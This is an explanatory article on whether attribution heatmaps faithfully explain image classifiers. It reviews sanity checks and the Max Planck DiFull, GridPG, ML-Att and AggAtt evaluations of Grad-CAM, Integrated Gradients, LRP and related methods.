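# Can attribution maps be trusted? Two studies from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics

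## What attribution maps are and why they are hard to check

An attribution map is a heatmap that scores how much each location in an image contributed to a neural network's answer. Researchers use these maps to find out why a classifier chose "dog" or "bicycle", and to catch classifiers that reach the right answer from the wrong part of the image. Both uses fail if the map does not match what the network did. Two papers from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, Germany, address this problem. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, Sukrut Rao, Moritz Böhle and Bernt Schiele (2022) asked how to tell whether a map reflects the network's computation, and how to compare the many methods of making maps on equal terms. Their journal version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic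 Evaluations* (2024), repeats the tests on deeper networks and also covers layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass the class score backwards through the network using chosen rules for dividing it up.

Amin Parchami-Araghi joined the three for the second paper, *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023), presented at the ICCV conference. They studied how best to use attribution maps to correct a classifier while it trains.

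### From class score to heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced their method in *Grad-CAM* with a photograph of a cat and a dog. A convolutional network turns the pixels of such a photograph into a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that each record where some pattern occurs. Further layers turn that stack into new ones, which respond to larger and more specific patterns. The last part of the network, the classification head, converts the final stack into one score per class, including "tiger cat" and "boxer". Each attribution map explains one of these scores. In the map for "tiger cat", positive numbers mark what raised the cat score and negative numbers mark what lowered it, so the map for "boxer" ought to look different. But some methods produce nearly the same map for both classes. Selvaraju and colleagues found this with Guided Backpropagation, a popular method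 that produces crisp, attractive maps.

Methods fall into three families. Gradient-based methods start from the gradient, which measures how fast the class score S changes when one input value xᵢ changes slightly. Input × Gradient (IxG) multiplies the two:

IxGᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, read this product as a first-order estimate of how the score would change if the input value went to zero. The estimate can go badly wrong where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a network with a single input x whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so IxG gives x no credit at all, although x is the only thing that could have produced the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IntGrad), adds up the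 gradients along a straight path from a blank baseline x′, usually a black image, to the real image:

IntGradᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5. The distance from the baseline is 2, so x receives an attribution of 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full change in the output. In general, IntGrad attributions add up to the score for the image minus the score for the baseline. The drawback is computing time, since averaging along the path takes between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network.

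Activation-based methods work from the feature maps instead of the pixels, usually those of the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM gives each feature map Aₖ one weight, the average of the gradient over all its locations, and adds the weighted maps:

αₖ = average over locations of ∂S/∂Aₖ
Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because they wanted to keep only the regions that count as evidence for the class. The resulting map is coarse. In the VGG network it has 14 × 14 cells, and software then enlarges it to the size of the photograph.

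Perturbation-based methods change the image and record how the score responds, without looking inside the network. Occlusion slides a patch across the image and records how far the score drops at each position. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) feeds the network many randomly masked copies of the image and gives a pixel a high value if the score tends to stay high in the copies that leave it visible. These methods work with any classifier, but they need many runs per image, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

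All of these methods explain a network after it has been trained. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) changes the network itself. An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products, which equals the length of the input vector times the length of the weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos neuron fixes the weight length at 1 and raises the size of the cosine to a power B. For an input of length 10 and a cosine of 0.5, the output is 5 with B = 1 but only 2.5 with B = 2, so a neuron gives a large output only if its weights point nearly the same way as its input. Training for high class scores therefore pushes the weights to resemble patterns in the images. Each layer also acts as a matrix whose entries depend on the input. Multiplying these matrices together gives a single matrix W(x), and the network's output is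 W(x) times the input x. A pixel's contribution to a class is its value times the matching entry of W(x), and the contributions add up exactly to the output. Böhle and colleagues point out that ordinary ReLU networks also reduce to a linear summary for each image, but people can rarely make sense of it, so the advantage of B-cos is mainly that its summary is easier to understand. W(x) is exact only for the image it was computed from, because the matrix changes when the image does.

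### Faithful or merely convincing

An attribution map can look convincing without being accurate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. A plausible explanation that isn't faithful may be worse than none. In their example, a judge sees a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds sensible but has little to do with how the program arrived at it.

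Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human ratings cannot establish faithfulness. People who do not know how the model works can only judge whether an explanation looks right, and people who do know would not need one. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, yet no highlight would reflect the model's reasoning. They also argue that claims of "inherent interpretability" need the same testing, which would apply to B-cos networks. They doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful and would prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness.

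Sundararajan and colleagues show an IntGrad map for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf under the insect also lights up. The method may have put attribution in the wrong place. But butterflies often sit on leaves, so the network may have used the leaf, in which case the map accurately shows that the network relies on a questionable cue. Networks do rely on such cues: in the 2023 paper, Rao and colleagues show one classifier that treats a person as evidence for a bicycle and another that mistakes a waterbird for a landbird because of the background. In these cases a user needs a map that highlights the person or the background, but a test that scores maps by how well they cover the object would give that map a low score.

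Deleting the pixels that a map ranks highest and checking whether the score collapses is not a conclusive test. An image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that separated a misbehaving method from a misbehaving model or from the side effects of altering the image, so they derived IntGrad from axioms. Axioms have not settled the matter either. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, compared many quality measures on eight datasets. They found that the measures seem to capture different properties, and that a method's results on one dataset need not carry over to another. Every such measure lacks ground truth, an independent record of which pixels mattered. *Enhancing Understanding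 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem for language models too.

### The 2018 sanity checks

Even without a right answer to compare against, researchers can look for attribution maps (also called saliency maps) that must be wrong. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) argues that a map that explains a trained network has to change when someone destroys what the network learned.

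They did this in two ways. For the weight test, they took Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, working from the output to the input. After each stage they recomputed the maps and measured their similarity to the originals. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact, and ran the test on smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. For the label test, they shuffled the training labels, so that an image's label was unrelated to its content, and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network with the same design trained on the correct labels.

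Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which follows the gradient backwards but discards its negative parts, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods did not change in the weight test, however much of the network was random. The outcome for IxG and IntGrad depended on the measure. The outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible after many stages of randomization, and the maps stayed similar when Adebayo and colleagues ignored plus and minus signs. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. They also ran an edge detector, which uses no trained network, and its output closely resembled some of the attribution maps. A viewer can easily mistake the outline of a bird for an explanation of the answer "bird".

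Two of IntGrad's three inventors had already objected to the IntGrad result, an early version of which appeared in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Their reply, *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), points out that IntGrad gives zero to every pixel that equals the baseline. Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, like the baseline, so the maps for any two networks agree on those pixels, which pushes the rank correlation close to 1. With the black pixels left out, the correlation dropped to about 0.4. The remaining correlation comes from the formula, which multiplies by the pixel value whatever the weights are. Even digit images multiplied by purely random numbers gave a correlation of 0.424. When the signs of the attributions were kept,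 the correlation went to zero. So IntGrad does respond to the weights, but a display that drops the signs can hide the response.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task confounds the test. If an image contains little besides one centred object, the maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight that object, and their similarity is not evidence against the method. They built tasks without this defect. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one, so it now passed. Their evidence is example maps from small tasks, which is enough to show that the failure depends on the task but not that Guided Backpropagation is reliable.

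Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight test and occlusion tests rank methods in conflicting ways. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP were much better than gradients, IxG and IntGrad at picking out the regions whose blurring changed the network's output. Binder, Weber and colleagues trace the conflict to two flaws in the weight test. First, a map of pure noise scores very well, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Second, randomizing from the top leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a stretch of grass, later layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after randomization.

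That second argument is no longer convincing at the final stage, when every layer is random, and Guided Backpropagation's maps did not change there either. Yona and Greenfeld's objection still applies at that stage. None of these critics denies that an explanation should depend on the model. The test still has a narrower use. It can raise a serious doubt about a method on a given task, but passing it does not establish faithfulness, and the size of the change is no basis for ranking methods. Researchers still run it on new designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

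### The localization score

The two Max Planck papers rely on a different measurement, the share of a map's positive attribution that falls inside a chosen region. In the 2022 paper Rao and colleagues call it the localization score. With A⁺(p) standing for the attribution at pixel p if it is positive, and for zero otherwise:

L = (sum of A⁺ inside the region) ÷ (sum of A⁺ over the whole image)

Suppose four photographs form a two-by-two grid, with a cat in the first tile, and the map for "cat" has positive attributions of 6, 2, 1 and 1 in the four tiles. The first tile's score is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. The baseline to exceed is the score of a map with evenly spread attribution, which is 0.25 here and 1/n² in a grid of n × n tiles. Negative attribution doesn't affect the score, however much there is or wherever it appears.

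The region can also be a bounding box, a rectangle that a person has drawn around an object. Rao and colleagues use this version, called the Energy Pointing Game (EPG) score, in their 2023 paper. The baseline then varies with the object, because an evenly spread map scores the share of the image that the box covers, such as 0.1 for a small bird or 0.7 for a bus that fills most of the frame.

As with the butterfly's leaf, a score of 0.6 has two possible explanations. Either the method misplaced 40% of the attribution, or the other three tiles really did raise the cat score. To rule out the second explanation, the tester has to know in advance which tiles could affect the cat score. In 2022, Rao and colleagues ensured this by disconnecting the other tiles from the class score.

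## Tests in which part of the image cannot affect the answer

The disconnected test grew out of an older one, the Grid Pointing Game (GridPG), which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021. GridPG needs no bounding boxes, because the tester builds the image and knows where each class is. Rao and colleagues ran it in four steps:

1. Run a trained classifier on the ImageNet validation photographs and keep those that it classifies with a confidence of at least 0.99.
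2. Pick four of these photographs, each from a different class, and join them into a 2 × 2 grid.
3. Feed the whole grid to the network. The convolutional layers process it as one picture, the classification head scores each position of the resulting feature maps, and the network averages these scores into one score per class.
4. Compute an attribution map for each of the four classes, and record its localization score, with the tile of that class as the region.

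With 500 grids, this gives 2,000 maps for each attribution method. The confidence threshold is meant to select photographs with little evidence for any class but their own. If a network classifies a photograph as a bicycle with 99% confidence, the photograph presumably contains little that the network would use as evidence for a dog.

That assumption can fail. In one grid, the top-left and bottom-right tiles showed dogs of two different breeds, and the network had classified both correctly as single photographs. In the grid, the Occlusion map for the first breed highlighted both dogs. Occlusion highlights a patch only if covering it changes the score, so the second dog did affect the first breed's score. It could do so because the averaging in step 3 lets every tile contribute to every class score. The map therefore gets a lower GridPG score even though it accurately shows what the network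 did.

### Disconnecting the tiles

Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity by changing the network. In their test, DiFull (short for "fully disconnected"), each tile goes through the convolutional layers separately, so no filter covers parts of two tiles. Each tile also has its own copy of the classification head, which receives only that tile's feature maps. The tester still computes a map over the whole grid to explain, for example, the "cat" score of the top-left head. The other three tiles cannot have influenced that score, so any positive attribution on them is an error of the attribution method. The test takes about as much computing time as GridPG because each separate pass covers only a quarter of the area.

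DiFull leaves the photographs intact and sets the connections from the other tiles to zero, so those tiles cannot affect the answer. Painting them black would not guarantee this, because a network can respond to the shape and position of a black square.

Rao and colleagues also made the test harder by putting a second photograph of the top-left class in the bottom-right corner. If that class is "cat", a method that highlights anything resembling a cat, whether or not the network used it, will mark both photographs. The repeated class would make a GridPG result meaningless, since both cats could raise the network's score for "cat", but it is not a problem in DiFull because each head is connected to only one tile. The researchers evaluated only these two corners, so they needed 1,000 grids to obtain 2,000 maps per method.

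Ordinary classifiers don't have four separate heads, and Rao and colleagues concede that DiFull is artificial. They therefore added a milder version, DiPart, in which the whole grid goes through the convolutional layers together, as in GridPG, and only the heads are separate. Filters near a border can then cover pixels from two tiles, so a little information leaks across. The results were very similar to those of DiFull, except mainly that gradient-based maps also marked a narrow strip beyond the border, which the network could have used.

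### Which methods marked the disconnected tiles

The 2022 tests used two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18. For the journal version, Rao and colleagues added five more, most of them deeper, and found the same pattern.

Gradient-based methods, including IxG, IntGrad and Guided Backpropagation, assigned almost no attribution to the disconnected tiles. Changing a pixel there doesn't change the score, so its gradient is zero, as is the gradient multiplied by the pixel value. The small errors came from enlarging coarse maps to the size of the image, which spreads some attribution across the tile borders. Layer-CAM, an activation-based method that weights each location of a feature map separately, was also close to perfect.

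Occlusion did well, since covering part of a disconnected tile leaves the score unchanged. It made some mistakes at the borders, where a patch can cover parts of both the connected tile and its neighbour, so the change in score is attributed to both. These mistakes grew when Rao and colleagues applied Occlusion to feature maps instead of pixels, because the patches were larger relative to the map.

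RISE did poorly. About half of its maps were noisy, with attribution scattered over tiles that had no influence. This happens because RISE gives each pixel the average score of the masked copies that leave it visible. If the average over all copies is 0.4, a pixel in a disconnected tile also receives about 0.4, although it has no effect on the score and should receive zero. Chance differences between the 1,000 random masks then add noise. Using 6,000 masks in part of the experiments gave similar results.

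Grad-CAM and its variants Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM failed more systematically. At the final layer, where people normally apply them, these methods concentrated attribution on both copies of the repeated class, although only one copy could affect the score.

### Why Grad-CAM marks both copies

Grad-CAM makes this error because its formula gives each feature map a single weight. For example, a simplified feature map that responds to cats might have only two locations, one in each corner that shows a cat, with an activation of 4 at both. The class score comes from the classification head for the top-left corner, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 in the bottom-right corner.

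| | Top-left (connected) | Bottom-right (disconnected) | Localization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 4 | |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | |
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 |
| IxG | 1 × 4 = 4 | 0 × 4 = 0 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 |

Grad-CAM first averages the gradients, which gives a weight of (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5, and then multiplies the whole feature map by that weight. Averaging loses the information about which cat mattered, which IxG keeps by multiplying by the gradient at each location. Including the other two tiles, with gradients of zero, would lower the Grad-CAM weight to 0.25 but leave its score at 0.5, because the attributions in both corners would shrink equally. Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM calculate their weights differently, but they also use one number per feature map and so lose the same information.

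Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, had already identified the averaging step as a fault. Their replacement, HiResCAM, multiplies activations by gradients at each location, which amounts to IxG at the final layer. They proved that, for a network whose head is a single fully connected layer, these products are the terms the network adds up to compute the class score, apart from a constant.

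DiFull rewires a network after training, but the same failure occurs in a network trained with the disconnection already in place. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) showed this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, using a VGG16 modified so that its head had no access to the lowest 9 of the 14 rows in the final feature maps. Because filters overlap, some of the lower part of the image still reaches the upper rows, but the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, cannot affect any class score. The trained network had the correct ImageNet class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of images. They then gave it images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the invisible part. Grad-CAM and related methods highlighted much of the invisible part. The paper also proves, for a simpler network with random weights, that given enough filters, Grad-CAM will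 on average give positive values to any part of the image that isn't blank, even if the head doesn't use it.

The practical effect depends on the network. An ordinary ResNet averages each final feature map over all locations and passes the averages to a single fully connected layer, so every location in a feature map has the same gradient. In the example above, both gradients would be 0.5, and Grad-CAM and IxG would both correctly give 2 and 2, since both cats would contribute equally to the score. Draelos and Carin proved that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same maps in networks of this kind. In the supplement to their 2023 paper, Rao and colleagues note that on a ResNet-50, final-layer Grad-CAM differs from IxG only in replacing negative values with zero.

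So Grad-CAM does not have this fault when applied to the final layer of an unmodified ResNet. DiFull causes the fault in a ResNet by connecting the head to one tile, which makes the gradients unequal. In a VGG network the gradients are already unequal because the fully connected layers can weight each location differently, so Grad-CAM can mark places that the network ignored.

### LRP and the equivalent network

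As LRP passes the class score backwards, each neuron receives an amount called relevance and divides it among its inputs. The contribution of input i to neuron j is its value times the connecting weight, zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. Under the z⁺ rule, which Rao and colleagues used for most convolutional layers, only positive contributions earn a share:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × z⁺ᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ z⁺ₖⱼ

Here z⁺ equals z if z is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose a neuron with relevance 2 has three inputs, which contribute 3, 1 and −2. The z⁺ rule passes back 1.5, 0.5 and 0. A rule that included negative contributions would pass back 3, 1 and −2.

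LRP did almost perfectly on DiFull because a connection with zero weight contributes nothing to the output, so LRP passes no attribution through it. But Rao and colleagues showed that this result depends on how the network is wired, even when its outputs stay the same. They inserted an extra layer between the feature maps and the classification head. Most of its neurons pass on the original signals unchanged. Two additional neurons sum the activations of the disconnected tiles, one with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign. The next layer gives both the same weight, so they cancel, and the new network produces the same output as the old one for every image.

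Suppose the connected tile contributes 2 to a neuron in the next layer and the two added neurons contribute +50 and −50. The sum is still 2, so the network's output doesn't change. The z⁺ rule ignores the −50 and divides the relevance in proportion to 2 and 50, so about 96% (50/52) goes to the added neuron that contributes +50, and from there it can flow only to the disconnected tiles. The localization score drops from 1 to about 0.04. When Rao and colleagues modified a VGG19 this way, nearly all of the attribution moved to tiles that had no influence on the output.

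This manipulation does not affect IxG or IntGrad. Both methods depend on gradients, and the gradients through the two added neurons cancel just as the signals do. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and made it one of the axioms behind IntGrad.

The construction proves that z⁺ maps can be badly wrong, but it doesn't show that they often are, because nobody would build such a network by accident. The map would misinform a user who wants to know which pixels affected the answer, although a defender of LRP could reply that the new network does process the disconnected tiles before cancelling the result. A similar problem can arise in ordinary networks, many of which contain batch normalization layers that rescale activations. Software can merge such a layer into its neighbour or convert it into a small convolution. Both leave the network's answers unchanged,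 but LRP may distribute relevance differently in the two cases.

### What a high DiFull score leaves open

A failure on DiFull is much more informative than a pass. Gradient-based methods pass by construction and would do so even on a network with random weights. Guided Backpropagation gets a near-perfect score, although its maps did not change when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights in the 2018 sanity checks.

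DiFull also doesn't test whether attribution is in the right place within the connected tile. A map that marks the cat's face and one that marks the carpet beside it both score 1. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a good DiFull score as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful method.

Finer tests require more knowledge of what the network uses. One approach is to write the network by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small models whose formulas determine the correct attribution of each input. As in IntGrad, these correct values depend on the baseline the tester chooses. Another approach is to control the training images. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The backgrounds do not help predict the shape, so a map that marks them is presumably wrong. Some of the shapes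 are very small, which exposes methods with coarse maps.

Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *GridVQA-X* to models that answer questions about images. Their pictures are grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as "How many blue pentagons are left of the red circle?" They trained two models with the same architecture on different pictures. The first model's pictures also contained blue pentagons in the wrong places, so it had to learn what "left of" means. In the second model's pictures, every blue pentagon was in the right place, so counting all of them always gave the correct answer.

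The second model learned this shortcut. It answered every question correctly on the kind of pictures it was trained on, but only 49% on the kind used to train the first model. It still correctly answered every question about those pictures that asked only about a colour and shape, so the skill it lacked was spatial reasoning. The first model answered nearly everything correctly. An explanation method that reflects what a model does should therefore produce clearly different results for the two models.

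Belsare and colleagues measured the share of attribution that fell on the objects needed for the answer, ignoring whether the attribution was positive or negative. For MultiViz, a gradient-based method, the share was about 0.44 for both models. Its highlighted areas also barely overlapped with the relevant objects, so a user could not tell from the maps that one model was taking a shortcut. MultiSHAP, which estimates how pairs of image regions and words jointly affect the answer, located objects much better. But its share was higher for the shortcut model (0.689) than for the model that reasoned about space (0.616), partly because it also marked the shapes in the wrong places.

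Belsare and colleagues count any attribution on those misplaced shapes as unfaithful, arguing that altering them cannot change the correct answer. This goes too far, because a model counting the pentagons left of the circle has to check the position of every pentagon, and moving one from the right of the circle to the left would change the count. A map that marks a misplaced pentagon may therefore accurately show what the model examined. DiFull avoids this problem because the other tiles have no connection to the score.

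## Comparing attribution methods on ordinary classifiers

DiFull detects attribution to tiles that could not have affected the class score, but it requires a rewired classifier, and people use attribution maps on ordinary ones. To compare methods on ordinary classifiers, Rao and colleagues returned to GridPG, in which an unmodified classifier processes the whole grid. They first had to address an inequality in the usual comparisons, which set a Grad-CAM map of the final layer against an IxG map of the pixels. In VGG19, which has 16 convolutional layers, Grad-CAM traces the class score back through the classification head only, while IxG traces it through the head and all 16 layers. Grad-CAM has the easier task because the final feature maps already respond to large, specific patterns that differ between classes.

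### Methods at the same layer

Their remedy, a multi-layer evaluation called ML-Att, compares all methods at the same layer. It splits the network in two at a chosen point:

f(x) = f_explain(f_pre(x))

The tester treats the output of f_pre as if it were the image and applies the attribution method to f_explain alone. For IxG at the final layer, the tester multiplies each value in the final feature maps by its gradient, sums the products at each location, and enlarges the result to the size of the grid, 448 × 448 pixels. For Grad-CAM at the input layer, f_explain is the whole network, so the only feature maps are the red, green and blue channels of the image. Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, and these weights cannot separate a cat from a dog.

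At the input layer, IxG and IntGrad did poorly on GridPG, with positive attribution nearly as likely to fall outside the correct tile as inside it. Grad-CAM did no better at that layer. It marked edges in all four tiles, and its median score was below the 0.25 of an evenly spread map. At the final layer, IxG and IntGrad scored about as well as Grad-CAM. Rao and colleagues later repeated the comparison at many depths in seven convolutional networks. In all seven, IxG and IntGrad improved steadily towards the final layer, whereas Grad-CAM scored poorly until just before that layer.

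On five of the seven networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet), the agreement at the final layer follows from algebra. Their heads average each feature map, which makes final-layer Grad-CAM the same as IxG except for negative values, which the localization score ignores. The gradient at that layer is also the same for every input, so IntGrad with a baseline of zero equals IxG. The two VGG networks have more complex heads, so the agreement there is an empirical finding. On VGG19, the final-layer scores of IxG, IntGrad, Grad-CAM and Occlusion for individual images also correlated strongly.

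Some methods did worse than others even when compared on equal terms. At the final layer of the VGG networks, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation gave noisy maps that were only slightly concentrated on the correct tile. RISE did poorly at every layer.

Users therefore face a trade-off when choosing a layer. An input-layer map covers the whole computation and has a value for each pixel, but it is often too noisy to read. A final-layer map is clear, but it leaves out nearly all of the network. It shows which cells of the last feature maps raised the score. Enlarging it assumes that each cell represents the patch of image beneath it, although overlapping filters also bring in information from elsewhere. Rao and colleagues leave the choice of layer to the user.

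### Averaged maps in place of chosen examples

Papers on attribution methods often show a few example maps, and the choice of examples can make a method look better than it is. Because GridPG puts the correct tile in a known place, Rao and colleagues could average maps over many grids. Their procedure, AggAtt, takes the maps for the top-left tile, sorts them from highest to lowest localization score, splits them into percentile groups and averages the maps in each group. The groups are 0–2%, 2–5%, 5–50%, 50–95%, 95–98% and 98–100%, which for 500 grids contain 10, 15, 225, 225, 15 and 10 maps. The end groups are small because most methods behaved consistently on the bulk of the images and differed mainly in their best and worst cases.

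The averages showed that RISE and Occlusion at the input layer localized well on about half of the images and produced scattered maps on the rest, so an author could illustrate either result with real examples. Every method also had a group of failures. In the worst groups for final-layer IxG and Grad-CAM, the maps marked other tiles that contained something resembling the class. As with the two dog breeds, the network may have actually used those features, and AggAtt cannot determine whether it did. AggAtt is also hard to apply to ordinary photographs, because the object's position varies and averaging would blur the maps.

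### Smoothing and batch normalization

Rao and colleagues then tried to get clear maps while still including the early layers. They blurred input-layer IxG and IntGrad maps with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, including both negative and positive values.

A small example shows why this can help. Suppose four neighbouring pixels in the cat tile have attributions of 5, −4, 3 and −2 for "cat", and four in the dog tile have 4, −5, 2 and −3. The positive values add up to 8 and 6, so the localization score is 8 ÷ 14 = 0.57. Averaging each group gives 0.5 for the cat tile and −0.5 for the dog tile, which raises the score to 1. The original values already favoured the cat tile, with sums of 2 and −2, but the score counts only positive values. In a ReLU network, the IxG values of all pixels add up to the class score, apart from constants called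 biases, so the sum over a neighbourhood approximates what that part of the image contributed.

On VGG11, IntGrad smoothed with a kernel 257 pixels wide scored higher on GridPG than final-layer Grad-CAM, even though IntGrad covered the whole network. Smoothing slightly lowered its DiFull score because blurring spreads attribution across tile borders. To check whether smoothed maps succeed and fail on the same images as final-layer Grad-CAM, Rao and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the two methods' localization scores. The table gives their results for a kernel 129 pixels wide.

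| Network | IntGrad, original | IntGrad, smoothed | IxG, original | IxG, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

A high correlation means that the two methods do well on the same grids, not necessarily that they mark the same pixels, though the example maps for VGG11 also look alike. The correlation also depends on the kernel size. For IntGrad on VGG11, it fell back to 0.71 at 257 pixels.

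Smoothing IxG hardly helped on the ResNets. Rao and colleagues blame batch normalization, which the ResNets have and the standard VGG networks lack. A batch normalization layer centres values on zero, which makes the sign of each value entering the next layer close to random. An input's sign determines whether its weighted contribution is positive or negative, so the signs in an IxG map lose their meaning. The information about whether a feature helped or hurt the class ends up in the biases, which IxG leaves out. To test this, they repeated the experiment on a VGG11 and a VGG19 with batch normalization, and larger kernels no longer brought any systematic improvement. Adding these layers is therefore enough to remove the benefit, although they did not test the explanation about signs directly. The explanation does fit the better results for IntGrad, whose attributions add up to the full change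 in the score from the baseline, with nothing left in the biases.

### Why LRP scores so well

In the journal version, one LRP configuration did better than every other method on GridPG and localized well at the input, middle and final layers alike. It used the z⁺ rule, which passes relevance back only through positive contributions. To find out how much depended on that rule, Rao and colleagues replaced it in most convolutional layers with the γ-rule, which multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ before dividing up the relevance. Suppose a neuron with relevance 2 has inputs that contribute 3, 1 and −2:

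| γ | Relevance passed to the three inputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1, −2 |
| 0.25 | 2.5, 0.83, −1.33 |
| no upper limit (the z⁺ rule) | 1.5, 0.5, 0 |

They tried values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25, as well as the z⁺ rule. Localization was poor for values up to 0.01, particularly at the input layer, but good at every layer for the higher values.

Rao and colleagues explain the jump by the signs of the contributions. At the final layer, LRP localizes well whatever the value of γ, much as IxG does. If the earlier layers then pass relevance back only through positive contributions, positive relevance stays positive down to the pixels, and the input-layer map localizes well too. But the map then leaves out whatever suppressed a neuron along the way. For example, a patch of sky that suppressed a feature of "cat" influenced the answer, but the z⁺ rule gives it no share of the relevance at that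 neuron. A higher γ can therefore raise the score without making the map a better record of the computation.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives adjustable variants of LRP and tests them on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, using 565 photographs in which the outline of the object is known. A standard LRP rule put 0.509 of its attribution on the object. A variant tuned for localization put 0.711 there, compared with 0.644 for the best existing methods. But the tuned variant was less faithful than the standard rule as measured by a deletion test (7.48 against 6.97). A lower number on this test means that the class score fell faster as the top-ranked pixels were removed. Favouring positive contributions need not reduce faithfulness, however. The γ-rule with γ = 2 localized well (0.644) and also did well on deletion (6.64).

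### A deletion test on 23 methods

Tests that use GridPG or object outlines give higher scores to attribution that falls where a person expects it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, compared 23 methods without assuming where the evidence lies. They divided each ImageNet validation image into 16 patches, blacked out one patch at a time and recorded how far the class score dropped. They then added up the attribution in each patch and computed the rank correlation between these sums and the drops, which would be 1 if both ranked the patches in the same order.

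One objection to deletion tests is that an image with a hole in it is unlike the training data. To address this, Hesse and colleagues trained each network further on images, half of which had one random patch blacked out. The extra training barely changed ResNet-50's accuracy (76.1% before, 76.9% after), but it changed which attribution method scored highest. Grad-CAM scored 0.342 before the extra training, ahead of IntGrad with a "uniform" baseline at 0.261. Afterward, IntGrad was ahead, 0.255 to 0.236.

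With a black baseline, IntGrad scored 0.196 and IxG only 0.07. These scores fit the smoothing results, because adding up signed attributions over a patch has much the same effect as blurring them. It also makes fine and coarse maps comparable, since each becomes 16 numbers. On ResNet-50, which has batch normalization, IntGrad again came fairly close to Grad-CAM, while IxG did not. When Hesse and colleagues removed the batch normalization layers, every method they examined improved. Signs mattered here too, since taking absolute values before adding up the patches cut IntGrad's score from 0.196 to 0.111, although it raised IxG's from 0.07 to 0.103.

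An input-layer method slightly outdid Grad-CAM at the final layer, where the task should be easier, which is in some tension with ML-Att. Hesse and colleagues suggest that final-layer maps are enough for simpler networks, but that taking all the layers into account helps in networks that are harder to explain. Scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers.

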